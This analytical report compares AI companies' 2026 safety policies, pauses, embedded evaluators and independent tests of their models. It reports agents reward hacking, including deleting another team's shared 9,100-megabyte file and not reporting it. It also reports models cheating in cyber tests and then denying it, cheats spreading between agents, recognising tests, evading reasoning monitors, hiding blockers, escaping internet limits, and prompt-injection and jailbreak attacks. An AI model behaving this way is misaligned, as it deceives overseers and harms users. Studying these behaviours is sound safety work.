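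Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and made a much larger change. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ most at the threshold for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of its AI development and have AI systems check them, and publish its findings for outside review.

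Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous tests, politics and the difficulty of acting alone. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such trials end. Anthropic had hoped that competitors and governments would act once a model crossed a threshold, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them. American politics had also turned towards growth and competitiveness. Anthropic also cited the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which considers RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and expects developers to need help from national security agencies to meet it.

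Anthropic says in its policy that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But pausing alone wouldn't necessarily make the world less safe. In the race model, when only the leader kept to a minimum level of safety, it lost the race, but a disaster still became less likely. To justify continuing, Anthropic also has to assume that its research and influence are worth more than the risk it would avoid by stopping.

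Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself, but points out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on the post at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, replies that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had meant one, and considers the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change.

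Karnofsky is right that version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But this was an exception to the rule, and employees or customers who relied on the rule had good reason to expect a pause. The timing also supports the critics, because Anthropic gave up its promise just as the promise might have begun to restrict it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence.

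The new policy requires Anthropic to explain itself more often. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, show the full text to at least 200 employees, and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. In April, Anthropic also clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Employees can use the reports to challenge a decision, but they can no longer cite a rule that requires the company to stop.

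### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise in a close race

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added a clause about competitors in the version of its framework announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure.

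Anthropic's policy sets out when it would delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated research. Comparing the two companies' rules shows how differently they treat a careless competitor:

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a clear lead | Its usual safeguards apply | It delays until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead |
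| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Its usual safeguards apply | It delays until its own are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | It may lower its own, but must stay above the competitor's | It makes no promise to delay |

Anthropic promises to wait when waiting would lose it relatively little ground, or when its competitors are careful too. In a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to cut safety is greatest, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI, the product-led company, has the stricter written rule for that case. Anthropic has the stricter rule for models that could help a novice with known biological weapons, because it promises to maintain its present protections against that danger whatever its competitors do.

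Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Several of the reviewers have long campaigned for stronger action against AI risks, which may make them stricter judges, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new texts. xAI isn't on the list, but its framework had no commitment to pause.

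### What the companies gave up in 2026

Written promises became weaker during a year in which developers held back more than ever before.

| When | What the company did | What it gave up | Why it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Federal customers | Its own choice |
| April | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | General sales of its strongest model | Its own choice |
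| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Training time | An incident, and partly its own framework |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Training and testing time | Incidents |
| September | Meta disclosed that it had delayed a Muse model | An earlier launch | Its own concerns about safety and security |
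| September | OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training time and internal use | An incident |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Failures in its own tests |
| By November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Part of its lead | Apparently its own choice |

The American military wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, because this could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic’s technology, and that the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had violated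 its right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The contract in dispute was worth up to $200 million, about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation could cost much more. Anthropic warns investors that customers may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but the military could still get AI from other developers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and said it limited the same two uses. xAI had already agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose.

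The company had not refused all military work. Amodei said at the time that defence and intelligence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. So the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep two particular limits, but it doesn't show a wider reluctance to help with attacks.

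Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting faults in software. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before similar models spread. No rule required this, since the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic sacrificed, because it was short of chips and might have struggled to serve an expensive model to everyone. The restriction also earned it goodwill from large customers. Even so, Anthropic held back its strongest model before any accident had embarrassed the company. Later, in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

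**OpenAI's pauses.** OpenAI had already committed to some of what it did in August, because its framework requires safeguards during the development of models at the Critical level. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model wherever stronger controls weren't in place. The two-week training pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the broader pause in September followed an agent's escape from its internet restrictions. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

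OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most informative of these. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI withheld it altogether, where one would expect a product-led company to release it on time in some limited form. But the decision followed a summer of incidents, when another failure could have brought lawsuits or legislation, so fear of those consequences may explain it as much as caution does. The gap before a newer release was also short. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz called the latest frontier model.

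Anthropic's August pause followed break-ins by its own models during badly configured tests, so it resembles OpenAI's pause. Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay in September while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. This is weak evidence of caution, because companies also restrict new models when they lack the chips to serve everyone. xAI announced no comparable pause, and Musk promised faster growth in the same month that he endorsed a call to slow down.

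### Proposals to slow down together

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. The signatories did not themselves commit to slowing down.

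Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that developers must now slow the improvement of their models. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too simple for researchers to learn from them how dangerous ones behave, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he wanted to use the extra time for alignment, interpretability, testing and better-run operations.

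His plan begins with embedded evaluators, who would let competitors and governments verify what a company says about its own pace. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would provide legal help, since competitors that coordinate on their own may break competition law. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Admitting them fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms can sustain restraint more easily when they can't hide new capabilities from one another.

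Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

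Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for restraint. A leader has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps every company in its current position. That is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the limits, even if the proposal is sound.

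Amodei moved closer to that view in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without people), and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

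Amodei also admits that leading the race speeds up the whole field, and that a company can encourage higher standards without being first, though with less influence. For example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but thinks that even Anthropic's standards remain badly inadequate. If he is right, getting competitors to compete on those standards doesn't make up for drawing them into a race for capability. He also complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful engineering can make the risks very small.

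### What the embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information.

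METR obtained these terms after a dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval before publishing anything.

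The METR team can't see customers' data or legally privileged documents, and it generally can't see the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will consider sharing details when they matter. These details could matter a great deal, because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning it writes out, and an evaluator who doesn't know the design may trust that written reasoning too much or too little.

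Six evaluators are also very few for a company of 5,300 employees, about one for every 900. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models improve. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank regulator chooses its own examiners and can order a bank to change its conduct. Anthropic itself chose METR, which can only publish.

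Still, the arrangement removes one of the easiest ways for a developer to break a promise, which is to do it in secret. OpenAI's version is harder to assess. Mowshowitz wrote in December that the company was allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluators, which leaves open how much they can see and whether they need permission to publish.

### Whether the labels predict restraint

The safety-led and product-led labels fit the circumstances in which the companies made these sacrifices better than they fit how much each gave up. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and restricted Mythos Preview before the summer's incidents, though no rule required it to do either. OpenAI's pauses and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra all came after its agents had caused trouble. This is consistent with iterative deployment, in which the company acts on problems once they appear. But OpenAI gave up training time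 and a major release, which is more than one would expect from a product-led company.

Musk's promise to accelerate fits a compute-led strategy, but it could also come from xAI's leadership or its position behind the leading developers. These explanations are hard to separate because there is no comparable sacrifice by xAI to examine. Meta's delay shows that a company without a safety-led strategy may also hold back a model.

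OpenAI and Anthropic could also bear the delays. The pauses with a known length lasted weeks, and Anthropic delayed its next model while its sales were growing fast and it had plenty of cash. Both companies were ahead of most of the field, so they could slow down and still compete. Mowshowitz also warns that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and that circumstances may have forced some of its choices.

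Anthropic's record is therefore better than its current promises, since it has twice made sacrifices that its policy didn't require. But past conduct binds a company less than a written rule does. If a careless competitor matches Anthropic with a model that can automate AI research, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer will decide whether to wait. The board and the trust will have to approve the decision only if the case for continuing depends heavily on the risks from the competitor.

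## Whether practices and models differ in safety

A company that manages risk carefully can still release a badly behaved model, because nobody yet knows how to train good behaviour reliably. A careless competitor can also improve its models' behaviour by copying the company's published methods. Outside assessors therefore measure a company's practices and its models' behaviour separately, judging practices mostly by reading documents and behaviour by running the models.

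### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest assessment of practices. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release and whether employees can safely report dangers. Seven experts graded the companies in six domains, each expert covering only the domains they knew. The institute converted the grades to points (A = 4, B = 3, C = 2, D = 1, F = 0) and averaged them.

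| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety (preparing for AI that matches or exceeds people) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
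| Overall score | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 0.65 (F) |
| Overall grade in December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |

Anthropic, a safety-led company, has the highest score. Its lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance, current harms and information sharing. The two got the same letter grade for risk assessment, but the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead there because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a wider range of outside testers. Overall, Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, while OpenAI is 1.63 points ahead of xAI. The other four companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) all scored below 0.9, and xAI finished behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

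OpenAI's fall from C+ to C since December 2025 may mean very little. Its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven experts graded a domain, a single expert marking OpenAI one full letter lower there would lower its overall score by 0.024 points (one divided by seven experts and six domains). xAI's fall is larger, at least 0.35 points, since a D starts at 1 point. But the institute added two indicators, on how companies handle serious incidents and on military use, and a new expert joined the panel, so part of any change could come from the method.

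The experts know which company they are grading, and one who admires Anthropic's research may read an unclear passage in its documents more kindly. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. It also campaigns for restrictions on AI, which affects its choice of indicators. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing provide little information about how a company tests its models: whether it answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

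xAI's failure to answer the survey also left the experts with less evidence, for instance about its policy on whistleblowers. The institute admits that it can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Still, the missing survey can't explain most of the gap. If xAI had matched Anthropic's B+ for information sharing, its overall score would have been about 1.03, still well below Meta's.

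The index also measures more than practices, because its grade for current harms rests partly on four sets of tests that researchers ran on the models. Averaging the letter grades for the other five domains leaves the five companies in the same order. The current harms domain also covers military work, where the panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. When asked about the company's possible role in one such strike, Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use hadn't crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic still got the best grade in the domain, which suggests that benchmarks and other indicators can outweigh criticism this serious.

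All of this describes practices in the spring of 2026. The experts graded the companies before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, before the pauses of August and September, and before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

### How often agents cheat

The most useful new source on model behaviour is a public tracker launched on 1 December by Gray Swan (2026), a testing company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. This is worth measuring even on trivial tasks, because Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

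The test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A model's score in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The scores below come from the tracker and from Faisal's account of it.

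| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
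| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The 3.3-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is too small to support a conclusion about the two companies. Each of the 25 scenarios has equal weight, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. The gap could come from a single scenario in which Claude tends to cheat. Faisal adds that the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

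Grok's result is harder to dismiss. Grok is 50 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and a few unlucky tasks can't produce a gap that large because it requires a difference in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios.

But Google's own models differ even more. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, although Google built both under the same leaders and safety framework. Anthropic also cut its rate from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. So a developer's training methods can change this kind of behaviour a great deal from one model to the next while its strategy stays the same.

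### Resistance to attackers

The companies rank in a different order on resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. An assistant summarising invoices might find a hidden instruction to forward them to a stranger. Gray Swan tests whether agents obey such instructions, using what it has learned from public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which model they are attacking.

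*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 models resisted these attacks best and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst. Attackers who had 15 attempts got past Nemotron 94.3% of the time. If the attempts were independent, each had only about a 17% chance of success. Two models' rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same number of attempts.

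Google's good result on prompt injection is consistent with its poor one on cheating. The results come from different Gemini models, but a single model could produce both, because a developer can train for one behavior and neglect the other. Resisting prompt injection requires an agent to ignore instructions from people who have no authority to give them, while avoiding cheating requires it to do what the person it works for meant, even when a shortcut would earn a better score.

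For chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are low rates for one attempt, but Faisal reports that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, and a person who wants a weapon won't stop after one refusal. Persistence also mattered in Gray Swan's November contest, in which 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 2.8% of the messages worked, and about three quarters of the participants never succeeded, but the rest produced more than 157,000 successful attacks.

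### Kolter, Nvidia and the independence of the tests

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan and its chief scientist according to Whitehead, also helps oversee safety at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that he sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, chairs its Safety and Security Committee, and may attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board as an observer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, still named him as the committee's chair in September. It reports that the committee can halt a model's release, and that Kolter testified during Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had already delayed some releases.

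Gray Swan, which ranked OpenAI's model first for honest work, has a co-founder who helps decide whether OpenAI's models are safe to release. This is a serious conflict of interest, though nothing suggests that it changed a score. Gray Swan's tests also put Google ahead on prompt injection. The UK government's results on cheating come from a different test and don't depend on Gray Swan.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests, has a written policy on conflicts of interest and lets anyone reuse the results. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. It sensibly keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but this means outsiders can't repeat the test and have to trust Gray Swan's count.

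Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on 12 of the 17 tests. Those 12 cover business risks such as data protection, harmful content and bias, and Nvidia includes them in its own set of evaluations, Model Risk Bench. They don't include the tests for reward hacking, prompt injection, or chemical and biological weapons. Nvidia isn't neutral either, since it supplies the developers and owns shares in Anthropic. Despite the partnership, Nvidia's own model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was also the easiest to break in the November contest, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded.

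### Cheating in simulated cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in July that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. It defined cheating as doing something prohibited or outside the task's scope in order to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When testers questioned the models afterwards, the models often did not admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

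Here Anthropic's model did better than OpenAI's, the reverse of Gray Swan's ranking. The models were older, the two testers defined cheating differently, and the tasks differed. Breaking into a simulated network is meant to be hard and takes some of the same ingenuity as cheating, while Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary work. Both results could therefore be correct, because an OpenAI model could be more honest than a Claude model when tidying a storage folder but less honest during a cyber exercise.

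### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In 2025 the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's models. The models are now out of date, but this is still a rare case of competitors examining each other. Anthropic used long simulated conversations about difficult or high-stakes situations, hoping to catch behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing would miss. It thought comparing findings was especially valuable because no single team could think of every useful scenario.

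OpenAI found the lowest rates of scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it serves, in its own o3 and in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Time to reason didn't always help, and Claude Opus 4 did worse with it. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were the models most likely to go along with malicious requests, such as help with terrorist attacks. However, o3 seemed better aligned than Claude Opus 4. This is one of the more believable findings of the exercise because Anthropic had every reason to prefer the opposite result. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models generally held up well against attempts to break their safeguards.

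OpenAI's best model did better than one of Anthropic's, but several other OpenAI models did worse. A comparison of one model from each company could therefore have put either company ahead, depending on which models were chosen.

### How far practices and behaviour agree

The table below puts the practice scores next to the two measures of cheating. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute's practice score | Cheating on ordinary tasks, newest models (Gray Swan) | Cheating in cyber tests (UK AI Security Institute) |
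|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% | 7.8% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% to 1.1% | 12.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 8.0% to 19.5% | – |
| Meta | 1.32 | – | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% | – |

For the four developers with scores on both, the order by practices is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The order by cheating on ordinary tasks is the same except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. The two orders are similar, but chance alone would produce a match at least this close one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders are this close to the practice order.

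The agreement also depends on which models represent Google. With Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of the Gemini 4 family, Google would drop below xAI, but on prompt injection it would move to the top. The comparison supports only the modest conclusion that xAI is behind the three leaders in both its practices and Grok's tested behaviour. It gives no reason to think that a customer who chose Anthropic for its better governance would get a better-behaved model than one who chose OpenAI.

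### Size, date and difficulty

Some differences between models have nothing to do with a company's attitude to safety. Google builds its Flash models to be quick and cheap, so a fair comparison would be with other developers' cheap models. The dates also differ, since the institute graded practices in June, while Gray Swan's newest scores are for models from November. In between, the year's incidents had given developers a strong reason to train against cheating.

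A low score can also mean that a task was easy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or working out the answer from nearby data. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may partly reflect skill, since a very capable agent can usually do an ordinary office task without needing a loophole.

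The environment a model works in affects cheating about as much as the choice of model. Simple changes that made test environments harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of the original rate, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed the task no less often. A business might therefore gain as much from locking down its systems as from switching to a better-behaved model. Asking the model not to cheat is less reliable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even when they mention them in their reasoning.

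Agents also behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. On new problems that started with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

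These results suggest that a low score for one agent may not predict how a large group will behave. If one agent in a hundred cheats and the others can see its work, the group's final cheating rate may depend more on how the developer connects the agents than on which model it uses.

### When a refusal counts as safety

A model can look safe by refusing to answer many questions. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 hard questions and gets 6 wrong, while another answers 95 and gets 35 wrong. The first misleads its user far less often, but it gives only 24 correct answers, compared with 60 from the second. The first is probably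 safer for a doctor checking a dose, but a student looking for ideas may prefer the second.

The newest attempt to deal with this problem is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines five sets of tests, one of which checks whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. Each model gets harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects. Its score is an average of how often it refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals.

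In an invented example, a score counts refusing harmful requests twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones scores 86. Another that refuses 93% and answers 95% scores about 94. A model that refuses everything scores 67. If only refusals of harmful requests counted, the order would be reversed, and the model that refuses everything would rank first despite being useless.

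The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgment, such as political bias and manipulation. It therefore does not measure whether an agent cheats. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, which may include filters, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without a separate filter, because a determined attacker could do the same. This reflects the danger realistically, but an open model could score worse than a closed one even if training had made them equally cautious. Nvidia and Microsoft helped to develop the list of risks that accompanies the index, and Gray Swan was among the supporters, so the two new public rankings are not fully independent of each other.

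SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how filters can hide a model's failure to refuse harmful requests. From 26 October, SecureBio received several versions of the model, including one with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. The fully protected versions refused all requests to help evade biological screening, but the version without the filters rarely did, unlike earlier OpenAI models in the same state. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new version that refused every request in the test.

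Customers would have seen no difference between those versions, but the difference could have been large for someone who stole the weights or for OpenAI staff using the model internally without the filters. The episode also reflects well on OpenAI's practices, because the company gave outsiders access to the unprotected model three weeks before release and corrected a fault that no ordinary user could have found.

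### Models that recognise tests

All of these scores are reliable only if a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in real use. In a system card passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

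A model that can recognise tests may cheat more often in real work than its score suggests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and never cheats on those, but cheats in 8% of the runs it takes for real work. Its measured cheating rate would be 0.8%, a tenth of its rate on real tasks. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating score in the table, behaves this way, but Gray Swan's score doesn't separate the runs in which a model suspected a test from those in which it didn't.

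Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may decide that nothing real is at stake and that any trick is allowed. The UK institute's finding that models often didn't call their cheating wrong is consistent with this explanation, but also with plain dishonesty. Evaluators can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount without knowing which effect is stronger.

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, can recognise when they are being tested. MIRI's review cites a March 2026 Anthropic report on how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web browsing. This probably distorts comparisons in favour of the most capable models, since noticing that a situation is artificial takes some skill. If the strongest models recognise more tests and behave better when they do, OpenAI and Anthropic gain an advantage over weaker competitors that is unrelated to safety. Keeping the questions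 secret, as Gray Swan does, stops developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from noticing that a scenario looks staged.

Developers can make tests harder for an agent to spot by copying recent real tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation based on how OpenAI's own staff use its coding agent, along with separate sections on models that reason about how testers will grade them. Outside testers can't easily build such simulations because they don't have the company's records, unless they work inside the company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic.

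Some faults also fall outside the usual definitions of cheating. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". An agent that exploits no loopholes but fails to mention that half of its task didn't work could still have a very low score for reward hacking.

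### One company for each strategy

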